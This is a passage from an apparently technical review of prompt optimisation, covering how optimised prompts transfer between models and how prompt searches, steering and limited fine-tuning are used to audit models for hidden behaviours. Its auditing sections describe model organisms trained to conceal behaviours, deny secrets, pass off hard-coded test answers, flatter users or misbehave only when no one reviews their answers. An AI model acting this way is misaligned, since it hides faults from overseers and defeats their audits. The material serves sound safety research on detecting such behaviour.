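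One possible explanation is that the examples give the move without any reasoning, which may reduce reasoning in models that rely on it. With the starting prompt, Gemini wrote about 14 tokens per answer, while Luna generated about 1,500 and Muse Spark more than 8,000. Lesort and colleagues did not test this explanation.

One experiment tested whether prompts that help with puzzles also help the same model play chess. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen played up to ten moves against the chess program Stockfish from each of ten starting conditions. None made significantly better moves on average with its optimised prompt. Gemini's average loss per move fell from 0.56 to 0.53 of a pawn, although the share of puzzles it solved had risen by 7.57 percentage points.

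### Two less favourable results

*Beyond the Answer*, from March 2026, is more pessimistic than Agrawal and colleagues. It concludes that optimised prompts rely on one model's habits and fail to generalise to others. It ran a version of GEPA with DeepSeek-V3.2, then tested the resulting prompts on GPT-5.4-mini, GLM 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tasks were GPQA, the science test, and proving algebra theorems in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check.

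If each test had 36 questions, as the scores suggest, one question is worth 2.8 points, and the numbers of correct answers with GEPA's initial and final prompts were:

| Model | Algebra | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (source) | 33 → 36 | 32 → 34 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 18 → 22 | 32 → 33 |
| GLM 5 | 33 → 34 | 32 → 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 → 18 | 29 → 29 |

The final prompt did not lower the score of any model it was transferred to. On algebra, GPT-5.4-mini improved by more questions than DeepSeek, which could improve by at most three.

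The paper's case against transfer depends largely on comparing the optimised prompt with a hand-written step-by-step one. The hand-written prompt did better on GLM 5's algebra test and on both of Claude's tests, but by only one question each time. The standard error of a score near 50% on 36 questions is 8.3 points, or three questions. These results are therefore compatible with either good or poor transfer, and they don't contradict the GEPA result.

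A search on Claude itself would also have helped to interpret the study. Without one, we can't calculate the retained gain or tell whether Claude gained nothing because DeepSeek's prompt didn't suit it or because no prompt would have made much difference.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) gives better evidence that transfer can fail. It moved optimised system prompts between 11 models and tested them on 400 questions from ANLI, a difficult set of natural language inference problems. Across pairs of different models, accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 points. With these prompts, each model mostly answered the same questions correctly as before.

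The task may explain much of the difference from GEPA's results. HotpotQA's brief starting prompts left out a lot of useful advice. Natural language inference, by contrast, can be explained in a single sentence, so an optimised prompt can add less that would help every model.

### Unreadable and adversarial strings

The evidence on whether unreadable prompts transfer badly to other models is mixed, and most of it comes from old or small models. They might transfer badly because they contain less that a different model could recognise as an instruction.

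Prompts that RLPrompt found on small models also worked on larger ones, but prompts from large models did worse on smaller ones, according to Lesort and colleagues' summary of the 2022 results. Small models may respond only to strong, common associations that larger models have also learned, while large models may also respond to patterns that small ones never learned. This would explain the asymmetry, but the results don't establish it.

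In the evil twins study, Melamed and colleagues also reported that their strings can transfer between models. We can compare models more exactly using the unnatural mathematics problems of Duan and colleagues, by calculating how much of the gap between the shuffled and natural text the optimised string closed for each model. That share was 40% for GPT-4o (28 of 70 points). It was 34% for Mistral 7B and 16% for Vicuna 7B, the two models used in the search, and ranged from 26% to 80% for the five other models.

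The optimised strings worked about as well on new models as on those used in the search. Some transfer was to be expected, because the search used two models at once and the strings kept many of the original words. Stronger models may also be better at reconstructing damaged text.

Short strings found with gradients on a single model seem to transfer less well. *DP-OPT* (2023) reports a 6.9% loss of accuracy when such prompts were moved to another model. In the same paper, prompts that a language model wrote as ordinary text performed competitively on larger models, including one from a different company.

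*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that adversarial strings optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

### Why some prompts transfer

The simplest explanation for transfer is that the prompt contains useful information about the task. The prompt that GEPA found for HotpotQA on GPT-4.1 Mini instructs the model to look for what the first search missed. That advice would help almost any model that can follow it. If GEPA found similar advice on Qwen3 8B, that would explain why so much of the gain on this benchmark transferred.

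*Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from questions about images. An optimiser model inspects the images that the target model got wrong, looks for recurring mistakes and adds advice about them to the prompt. The resulting prompts resemble an expert's checklist, with, for example, an instruction to read a chart's axes, units and legend before comparing values.

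One study optimised prompts on three models and used them unchanged on a fourth, Qwen3.5-4B, which averaged between 71.5% and 73.1% accuracy on eight benchmarks with the transferred prompts. It averaged 75.0% with a prompt optimised on it by the same method, and 70.3% with one optimised on it by TextGrad, which didn't give the optimiser model the images. The same optimiser model wrote all these prompts, so a difference in writing ability can't explain why the transferred prompts scored about 2 to 3.5 points lower than the one optimised on Qwen3.5-4B by the same method. The gap more likely reflects how well each prompt fits the receiving model.

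Jev's success on the chess benchmark may also come from useful content in the prompts. Jev chooses from a list of legal moves instead of writing its answer, so it can't lose points for bad formatting. A search on Jev therefore rewards only prompts that lead to better moves. For a model that writes its answers, a search can also reward instructions that fix its formatting mistakes. Muse Spark, for example, gave an illegal or unreadable move 9% of the time with the starting prompt. Comparing the text of the seven transferred prompts would be a good way to check this explanation.

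The prompt optimised for Gemini lowered other models' scores, which its useful content doesn't explain. The drop suggests overfitting, in which a search adapts the prompt to the source model's quirks. Unlike a prompt that scored best by chance, an overfitted prompt can keep helping the source model on new questions and fail only on other models.

In an extreme case, *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortens the solved examples in a prompt as far as possible while one particular model still gives the right kind of answer. The prompt shortened for Qwen 2.5 32B failed on all five other models in the study. Shortening removes the parts that the source model doesn't need, but another model may need them. The receiving model also matters, since Qwen 2.5 72B averaged 95.4% with prompts shortened for other models.

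Prompts may also transfer because models have similar internal representations. Continuous prompts, which are trained vectors that a model receives in place of words, depend on this similarity to transfer. In *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* (2023), researchers moved such vectors directly between large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, two older models whose vectors have the same length. Accuracy on a test of factual recall was 6.27% in one direction and 0.49% in the other.

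Vectors can fail to carry over between models even when text does, as a small example shows. Suppose a network computes two internal numbers, $a$ and $b$, and outputs $a + 2b$. A second network computes the same numbers but stores them in the opposite order, with the weights swapped to match. Both networks then give the same output for any text. But adding 1 to the second stored number raises the first network's output by 2 and the second network's output by only 1. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version of this result in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) and find the same pattern in experiments.

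Readable prompts can therefore transfer between models with different representations, as long as the models respond to the text in similar ways. Representations may matter more for unreadable strings. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) found in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* that the internal changes a string causes predict its transfer better than the similarity between requests does.

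Shared training data could explain why different models respond to text in similar ways. If so, prompts should transfer best within a model family, whose members probably share much of their data. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) trained a prompt-writing system on Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested the system's prompts on two other Gemini models. On a bracket-matching task, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 47.5% and the larger model's from 72.5% to 80%. These results fit the explanation, but the study didn't test models from other families for comparison.

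Prompts that GEPA optimised on a Qwen model kept most of their gain on an OpenAI model, so prompts can carry over between model families. Shared training data could still explain this, because models from different companies learn from much of the same public text. A proper test would train two otherwise identical models on different data and try each model's prompts on the other, which none of these studies did.

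Similarity between models can't fully explain how well prompts transfer. Similarity is symmetric, so on its own it would predict equal transfer in both directions. *Surrogate Fidelity* found that moving a prompt from one model to another often had a different effect from moving a prompt the other way, and RLPrompt's results show a similar imbalance. The quality of the source prompt, the receiving model's ability to follow it and the room for improvement must also matter.

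The best-supported explanation for why readable prompts carry over to other models is that their content is useful. When they do harm, overfitting is the best explanation. The evidence that transfer depends on the models' representations is strong for continuous prompts but weaker for text prompts, and the evidence that it depends on shared training data is only indirect.

### Optimising on cheap models

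If prompts transfer well, a team can save money by searching on a cheap model and using the result on an expensive one. Oved, Pony and colleagues tested this on four tasks with 11 models in *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong* (2026). In their setup, a cheap model answers the questions during the search, a strong optimiser model rewrites the prompt, and a third model uses the final version.

The saving comes from the number of calls that each job needs. Suppose a GEPA search makes $A$ attempts to rewrite a prompt, compares the old and new versions on a minibatch of $b$ questions each time, and scores the $K$ versions that pass on $N$ validation questions. If $c_{\text{answer}}$ and $c_{\text{rewrite}}$ are the costs per call, the total cost is about

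$$C \approx (KN + 2Ab)\,c_{\text{answer}} + A\,c_{\text{rewrite}}$$

With 80 attempts, 20 passes, 300 validation questions and minibatches of three, the search needs 6,480 answers but only 80 rewrites. Using a cheaper model for the answers therefore cuts most of the cost. Rewrites still accounted for a median of 27% of spending in the cheap searches, because each one is long and uses an expensive model.

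Oved and colleagues compared each cheap search with a full search on the model that would use the prompt. The cheap search matched or beat the full one in 36 of 48 comparisons. It cost 5.6 to 14 times less for two groups of models, and 25 to 54 times less for Gemini models, which wrote long reasoning for every answer during the full searches. Prompts from the cheap search scored 2.8% higher on average.

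These figures overstate how well the prompts transferred. In the full searches, the receiving model also had to rewrite its own prompts, while the cheap searches had a strong optimiser model. A separate experiment on IFBench varied the two jobs independently. Claude Haiku 4.5 used the final prompt in every case:

| Model answering during the search | Optimiser model | Score on Claude Haiku 4.5 | Search cost |
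|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.5% | $1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.6% | $3.11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | $22.17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 56.0% | $28.52 |

The cheap search with Sonnet 5 beat the full Haiku search by 7.5 points. But when Sonnet 5 rewrote the prompts in both searches, using GPT-4.1 Nano for the answers lowered the score by 1.4 points. This is the fairer estimate of the loss from transfer, and it is small given the saving of about $25. With Haiku as the optimiser model, the loss was 7.6 points. A strong optimiser model seems to write prompts that other models can use, while a weaker one may write prompts that work mainly on the model that answered during the search. This result also makes it more likely that part of the loss in the GEPA experiment came from how Qwen3 8B wrote the prompts.

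Oved and colleagues suggest that searching on a weak model also improves transfer because it fails when instructions are ambiguous, so the optimiser model has to spell out requirements that a stronger model would have inferred. The prompts from the weak-model searches fit this explanation, as they were typically 29% longer than those from the full searches and contained more commands and prohibitions for their length. But the paper acknowledges that the two kinds of search also used different optimiser models, so the extra detail may come from the optimiser model instead of the weak model.

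If the cheap model used for the search fails every question, all prompts score zero and the search has no basis for choosing between them. Searching also won't help much when the receiving model doesn't need a better prompt. On LiveBench-Math, the starting prompt scored within 1 to 4 points of every optimised one.

### Adapting a prompt to a new model

Oved and colleagues mostly moved prompts from cheap models to more capable ones. They cite *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) for evidence that prompts can lose much of their benefit when they move between models of similar ability, a problem Wang and colleagues call model drift.

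PromptBridge rewrites an old model's prompts for a new model. For each of a small set of calibration tasks, it first optimises one prompt for the old model and one for the new model. From these pairs, it learns how prompts for the two models tend to differ, and it uses that pattern to rewrite prompts for other tasks.

Because this approach changes the prompt, it isn't strictly transfer in the sense of retained gain. It also requires searches on the receiving model, though only for the calibration tasks. These searches are therefore easier to justify for a company with hundreds of prompts to move than for a team with one, which could simply optimise its prompt again. The approach also depends on the two models differing consistently across tasks. If examples help one model on chess puzzles but hurt it on document searches, a mapping learned from chess puzzles could make prompts for document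 searches worse.

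## Searching for hidden or unintended behaviour

A prompt search can look for bad behaviour as well as good answers. The searcher replaces the task score with a measure of how often a prompt makes the target model, say, claim to have run code that never ran, and keeps the prompts that score highest. Researchers use the term elicitation for bringing out a behaviour or capability that a model has but doesn't show under ordinary prompts. Developers want to do this before release because a deployed model will answer far more prompts than anyone can test.

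### Three ways to get a behaviour from a model

Suppose a search returns a prompt that produces an unwelcome answer. This tells us little about the model until we know which of three things happened:

- The model has a standing tendency, which it shows on many ordinary prompts. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained some models to flatter users, and those models do so in everyday conversations.
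- The behaviour is triggered, so it appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue. One model in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) answers entirely in French when it receives a hidden trigger token.
- The prompt supplied the behaviour by asking for it. In experiments by Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, some searches made a model produce a given text by telling it to repeat that text.

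A model that repeats an odd sentence on request has only followed an instruction. To check for this, an auditor can delete everything in the prompt that names, requests or demonstrates the behaviour, leave the rest alone, and run the new version many times. The results are easiest to read next to the rate on ordinary prompts:

| Prompt the search found | Same prompt without the description | Ordinary prompts | Likely explanation |
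|---|---|---|---|
| Often | Often | Often | Standing tendency |
| Often | Often | Almost never | Trigger |
| Often | Almost never | Almost never | The prompt supplied it, or the deleted words were the trigger |

Some prompts produce unintended behaviour without any editing. In *WeirdChat*, a catalogue of strange model behaviour, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) report that DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to a question about the ethics of an overcrowded lifeboat, although the question was in English and didn't mention Russian.

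The last row of the table is ambiguous. For example, another model in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors* mixes French phrases into its English when the prompt contains a French cue. Deleting the cue would stop the behaviour, even though the behaviour came from training. Running the same prompt on a similar model that lacks the suspected behaviour resolves the ambiguity. If the cue has no effect on that model, the cue is a trigger, but if that model reacts in the same way, the prompt probably supplied the behaviour.

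Many prompts hint at a behaviour without asking for it. Inkling, an open model, answered a question about grout cleaner with a sexual suggestion that the user hadn't asked for. But the question described the user as on hands and knees and "getting so dirty", which could be read as innuendo. A plainer description of a tired person cleaning a floor might get a plain answer. Other behaviours can only appear in certain situations. For example, a model can't agree with a user's mistake unless the user makes one. The auditor should therefore remove any request for the behaviour but keep the situation that makes it possible.

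### Searching from a written description

Li and colleagues, some of whom work at the non-profit lab Transluce, train language models called investigators to write prompts that elicit a chosen behaviour from a target model, mainly Llama 3.1 8B. A rubric describes the behaviour as a question about the output and the desired answer, and a judge model estimates how well the output fits. For example, the question might be why veins look blue, and the desired answer might be the false claim that the blood in them lacks oxygen.

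The mathematics is simpler when the goal is an exact text $y$. Let $q(x \mid y)$ be the probability that the investigator writes prompt $x$ for that text, and let $P$ be the target model's probabilities. The investigator's training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y \mid x)\big] \;+\; \beta_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(x \mid y)\big] \;-\; \beta_2\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(x)\big]$$

The first term rewards prompts that make the text likely. The second rewards variety, since it is high when the investigator spreads its probability over many prompts. The third penalizes unnatural prompts, because $-\log P(x)$ is large for gibberish like the prompts GCG finds. The weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how much variety and fluency count.

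Training has three stages:

1. Run the target model on ordinary prompts and record its answers. Then train the investigator on the same pairs in reverse, so that it learns to guess a prompt from an answer.
2. Have the investigator write several prompts for each text, and train it to prefer those that make the text more likely.
3. Repeat the second stage, with a lower reward for prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would have written.

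The last stage addresses investigators' tendency to settle on asking for repetition. Its reward is $\log P(y \mid x) - \lambda \log q_{\text{old}}(x \mid y)$, where $q_{\text{old}}$ is the average of the earlier investigators. Suppose a request for repetition has a $\log P$ of −0.5 and a $\log q_{\text{old}}$ of −10, and a less direct prompt has −3 and −40. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the rewards are 1.5 and 5, so the less direct prompt gets the higher reward even though it makes $y$ less likely. Later rounds found prompts that open with a heading or a summary and lead naturally into the text. The new reward makes behaviour supplied by the prompt less common but doesn't rule it out, because a summary still describes the text.

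Like RLPrompt, this method needs the target model's token probabilities but not its gradients. The investigators elicited hallucinations in 85% of attempts and unusual behaviours taken from a psychology manual in more than 80%. A prompt that already contains the false claim about veins could score as well as one that doesn't, so these figures don't show how often the models would have made the error unaided.

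The judge must be designed as carefully as the prompts, because a search will find any gap in its rubric. The first self-harm rubric for *WeirdChat* counted advice to put ice on the skin as self-harm. Chowdhury and colleagues had people label the transcripts that the search found, and revised each rubric until the judge's verdicts matched the human labels.

### Estimating the rate of a rare behaviour

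If a behaviour appears in one response out of a million, almost every candidate prompt will score zero, and the search can't tell which prompts are better. Transluce's 2025 work *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* addressed this with the propensity bound, or PRBO. According to the summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, PRBO is a lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses meet a written criterion, and Transluce used it to guide the training of prompt-writing agents. The agents got models to encourage self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. The target models came from the Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 families.

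Lower bounds of this general kind usually rely on a second source of outputs, $g$, that shows the behaviour more often than the target model does. Let $J(y)$ be the judge's probability that output $y$ shows the behaviour. The true rate for prompt $x$ is $r(x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\,J(y)$, and

$$\log r(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim g}\big[\log P(y \mid x) + \log J(y) - \log g(y)\big]$$

This holds because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Suppose $g$ always produces one short harmful reply, which the target model would give with probability 1 in 100,000 and which the judge rates at 0.9. The rate is then at least 9 in a million, and may be higher because other replies could show the behaviour too. A search can use these bounds to prefer this prompt over one with a bound of 9 in a billion, although a thousand ordinary samples from either prompt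 would probably not show the behaviour.

For *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury and colleagues searched for unexpected behaviour in six open models, including Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Nemotron 3 Ultra. One method used the models' internals to evolve prompts towards a behaviour, and the other used only black-box access to generate and test prompts in bulk. To estimate directly how often the behaviours occurred, the team grouped similar prompts into more than 1,300 patterns and sampled many new responses for each. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of the new responses and others consistently.

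New responses are needed because selection inflates the observed rate of the behaviour, just as it inflates the scores of optimised prompts. If 1,000 prompts each have a true rate of 1% and the search tries each once, about ten will show the behaviour, and each of those will have an observed rate of 100%. Three hits in 300 new responses give an estimated rate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

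Both kinds of estimate apply to a given prompt. How often users would see the behaviour also depends on how often they write similar prompts, which neither method measures.

### AuditBench: finding a behaviour nobody has described

An auditor often doesn't know what to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this situation with model organisms, which are models trained to have a known hidden behaviour so that researchers can check whether a method finds it. They made 56 from Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviours. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, one passes off hard-coded test answers as complete programs, and one gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic.

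Four versions of the model were trained to show each behaviour, two on example conversations and two on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown it. In each pair, one version was then trained on evasive answers to questions about its behaviour, and the other was trained with KTO, a stricter procedure that also penalised answers that revealed the behaviour.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It was told that there was a hidden behaviour, but not which one. It could set system prompts and hold conversations, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if a judge model found the right behaviour among them. Each figure below is based on 896 runs, 16 per model.

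| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Three sampling tools, used by the agent directly | Change the format in which the target model receives text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | The target model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | The target model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
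| Prefilling with generated prompts | The target model continues a reply whose opening words are fixed | 51.6% |
| Petri | Supplies transcripts from a separate automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Alters the target model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used the same sampling techniques as the three that brought no improvement, but in the best tools an auxiliary model wrote the prompts instead of the agent. The auxiliary model generated a diverse set of prompts, ran the target model on all of them and returned the results together. When the agent wrote the prompts itself, it never used text completion in two thirds of the runs where that tool was available. When it used prefilling, it often chose opening words that the target model would have produced anyway.

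Diverse prompts can help expose a behaviour that needs a trigger, as they did with the model that favours Anthropic researchers. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed this behaviour, because the agent investigating the model had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When the auxiliary prompts made the model write users' messages, it wrote messages from users who mentioned working there. The agent then posed as staff of different companies, and it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

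Part of the advantage may come from trying more prompts. The 25,000-token limit didn't include what the tools returned, so an agent whose tool ran a batch of prompts could get more of the target model's output within it. Giving the plain agent an equal number of outputs would separate the effect of quantity from the effect of diversity.

Success rates also differed widely between models, which the overall averages don't show. Text completion with generated prompts succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents, which implies an average of about 31% on the two trained on conversations. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour is likely to write similar documents when asked to continue raw text, so this tool suits those models. On models trained on conversations and then given the stricter training, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points,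 and most lowered it.

Extra information can mislead an agent. With transcripts from Petri, the agent identified models that give in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them, but it identified models with strong views on animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Agents with the transcripts asked the target model about a third as many questions of their own. Honesty steering made models confess to faults they didn't have.

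Tools that read the target model's activations helped with some models. On the easiest group, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. A tool that picks out the concepts active inside the model increased the number of runs that found one behaviour in that group, scepticism about AI regulation, from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. Two of the tools with generated prompts found it in 15.

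### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, studied hidden knowledge rather than hidden behaviour. They trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. The first gives hints about a secret word, the second follows a coded instruction, and the third tailors its advice to the user's gender, which it learned in training. A smaller language model, the auditor, then had to guess the secret from the output of each elicitation technique.

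Techniques based on prefilling, which fix the opening words of a reply, did best in every setting. Techniques that read activations also helped, but less. The opening words in these experiments implied only that there was a secret, so if the model completed the sentence with the right word, that word must have come from the model and not the prompt.

In *AuditBench*, by contrast, prefilling did not raise the success rate when the agent used it itself. The results probably differ because Cywiński and colleagues applied each technique themselves and gave the auditor the results, whereas the *AuditBench* agent had to decide when to use the tool, choose good opening words and interpret the output. Their secrets were also easier to find, since the auditor knew what sort of secret to look for and could guess gender correctly half the time.

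Some black-box techniques require more access than a chat window provides. For example, having a model continue a half-written user message requires a service that accepts input in that form.

### BLOOM-WILT: steering the answers as well as the prompts

Bloom is an auditing tool from Anthropic. Given a short description of a behaviour, a language model writes scenarios in which the behaviour might occur, plays the user in each and scores the target model from 0 to 10. Bloom doesn't adapt its questions to the target. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) adds two forms of search. G-PAIR rewrites the simulated user's strategy based on which earlier conversations scored well, and LogitTilt changes how the software picks the tokens of the answer.

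LogitTilt runs the target model twice at each step, once normally and once with added text that calls for the behaviour. It then multiplies the two sets of probabilities. With $p$ for the normal distribution, $p_b$ for the other and $\beta$ for the strength of the steering,

$$\text{new probability of token } t \;\propto\; p(t)\; p_b(t)^{\beta}$$

If two tokens have normal probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the behaviour-seeking run gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the products at $\beta = 1$ are 0.07 and 0.27. The second token's chance rises from 30% to 79%. Tokens that are very unlikely in the normal run remain very unlikely to be chosen.

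The table shows results for encouragement of self-harm in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. The score is the judge's average rating as a percentage. All methods except the single attempt had the same computing budget.

| Method | What it searches over | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom, one attempt per scenario | Nothing | 23.5% |
| Bloom, best of several attempts | Nothing | 51.0% |
| Token-by-token search (BEAST-in) | The user's message | 31.7% |
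| G-PAIR | The user's strategy | 66.2% |
| LogitTilt | The answer | 99.5% |
| Both (WILT) | Strategy and answer | 100.0% |

Searching for better prompts helped only when a language model rewrote the whole strategy. Adding tokens one at a time did worse than asking the same sort of question several times and keeping the worst answer. Most of the gain came from steering the answers, which isn't prompt search in the usual sense. The combined method, WILT, scored higher than Bloom in 30 of 32 settings across four small models and eight behaviours. Bloom alone made Qwen3.5-4B look more than 30 points safer than Llama 3.2 3B on three behaviours, but with WILT the two looked equally unsafe.

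LogitTilt uses text that asks for the behaviour, so one could object that it only produces behaviour the text supplied. To try to address this, Skapars and Manino have their judge give lower scores when the simulated user asks for the behaviour directly, and they check how probable each answer is under the unsteered model. WILT's answers were at least as probable under that model as Bloom's.

But a score of 100% does not mean that the behaviour appears in every reply. In a separate comparison with single replies, Skapars and Manino counted how many ordinary samples it took for the best one to match a single steered sample. The number ranged from 11 to 898, and was highest for self-harm encouragement in Qwen3.5-4B. The unsteered model can therefore produce such answers but seldom does.

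LogitTilt also needs the target model's next-token probabilities, so it won't work with services that return only text, which seems to be the case for most leading commercial models. G-PAIR can run on text alone. The study tested no target larger than about 4 billion parameters.

### Comparison with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning offers a way to look for a triggered behaviour without finding its trigger. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model briefly on blatant examples of a behaviour while allowing only a small share of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere should pick it up faster than one that has to learn it from scratch. Their measure compares the score after limited training with the score after unrestricted training:

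$$R = \frac{\text{score when a fraction } p \text{ of the weights can change}}{\text{score when all of them can change}}$$

Letting 3% to 25% of the weights change usually worked. If too few can change, no model learns anything, and if all of them can, every model learns the behaviour and the difference between models disappears.

Kane and colleagues trained five small models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Ten standard prompting techniques failed to distinguish these models from their well-behaved controls, but limited fine-tuning distinguished all five. The comparison is somewhat unfair to prompting, because an auditor who thought to say that nobody would review the answers would have found the trigger at once.

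They also tested a natural behaviour. The search behind *WeirdChat* had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights free to change, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two, so two very different methods gave consistent results. But the false claims may be easier for any model to learn, since they look much like normal helpful answers. Fine-tuning a model that doesn't make such claims would test this. Kane and colleagues ran this kind of test for displays of distress in Gemma 3 27B.

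| | Prompt search | Limited fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor must provide | A description, or only time for an agent to explore | Hundreds of examples of the behaviour |
| Access needed | Text, sometimes token probabilities | The ability to train the model |
| Effect on the weights | None | Changes them |
| Result | A prompt and an answer that anyone can check | A learning speed to compare with controls |
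| Identifies the trigger | If it succeeds | No |

Kane and colleagues haven't established how often their method misses a behaviour or reports one that isn't there. For now, it is probably most useful for helping auditors choose which behaviours to investigate with a longer prompt search.

### What a failed search rules out

Suppose an auditor draws $n$ prompts at random from the kind of prompts that users send, runs each once and never sees the behaviour. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of this is $(1-r)^n$. Setting it to 5% and solving for $r$ gives

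$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 prompts without a hit, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. For a model with many users, that isn't very reassuring:

| True rate | Chance that 3,000 prompts miss it | Expected cases in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 10 |

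The auditor would need about 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 100,000 at least once. This calculation assumes that the judge recognises every case. If it recognises only 60% of them, the 95% upper bound on the rate after 3,000 prompts without a hit is about 0.17%.

More importantly, the bound applies only to the distribution the prompts came from. Random everyday questions would never contain the hidden token that makes a model answer in French, however many the auditor tried. Prompts written by a language model may differ from real ones in less obvious ways. Skapars and Manino point out that generated scenarios can look artificial, and a capable model may recognise a test and behave differently.

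In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict behaviour that may be too rare to appear in a count of hits. They estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the behaviour, and use the largest values in the test to forecast what will happen with many more prompts. For example, a behaviour might have an overall rate of 1 in 100,000 because one prompt in 1,000 has a 1% chance of producing it and the rest have none. A test with 3,000 prompts would include about three that can produce it. Running each once would probably show nothing, but good estimates of their elicitation probabilities would reveal the problem. If instead every prompt had a 1 in 100,000 chance, none would stand out. The forecast still depends on the test prompts resembling those that users will send.

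An optimised search gives no bound like $3/n$, because it doesn't draw prompts at random. It may make 3,000 attempts that are all small variations of one idea. If it fails, the behaviour may be absent, the optimiser model may not have produced the kind of prompt that triggers it, or the description may have been slightly wrong. A hit proves that the model can behave like this, but doesn't show how often it will.

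A failed search is still evidence if we know how often such searches succeed when there is something to find. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and uses a method that finds such behaviours 58% of the time, as the best *AuditBench* tool did. After a failure, the chance is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.42}{0.2 \times 0.42 + 0.8} \approx 9.5\%$$

If the search had a 22% success rate, the average across tools on the hardest *AuditBench* models, the chance would fall only to about 16%. Repeating the same search helps less than one might hope, because runs tend to miss the same things. For example, ordinary conversation missed one model's scepticism about AI regulation in 15 of 16 runs.

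### From planted behaviours to natural ones

That calculation applies a success rate from planted behaviours to a model whose behaviours, if any, arose naturally. The main open question about the approach is whether this is legitimate.

One reason for doubt is that planting a fault changes the model in detectable ways. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations, so their models may be easier to audit than ones whose faults developed gradually. Cywiński and colleagues tried to reduce these changes in two of their families by mixing in ten times as much unrelated conversation. This objection applies mostly to methods that read activations, which prompt search does not do. But text completion did far better on models trained on documents, so the method of planting can affect black-box results too.

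Activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, have a related problem. According to the summary of a study by Fornasiere and colleagues in MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026), these oracles work when an identifiable round of fine-tuning added the behaviour, because an earlier version of the model without it exists. When a behaviour emerged in the original training, there is no such version, and the oracle may share the model's blind spot. There is always an earlier version of the model without a planted behaviour, so a benchmark made only of planted behaviours would overstate how well oracles work.

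*AuditBench* may also underrate prompt search as a way to find accidental quirks. Researchers trained its models to deny what they do, whereas nobody trained DeepSeek-V4-Flash to hide its Russian. Many natural faults are probably rare but not concealed, so a search that tries enough varied prompts will find them. For a model that has learned to conceal something, *AuditBench* may rate prompt search about right or too generously.

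There is direct evidence that search finds natural behaviours. *WeirdChat* has more than 1,300 patterns that nobody planted. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that Anthropic's agents, developed on a model with a planted objective, also found notable behaviours in a real audit of Claude 4. These results give some support for generalising from planted behaviours to natural ones.

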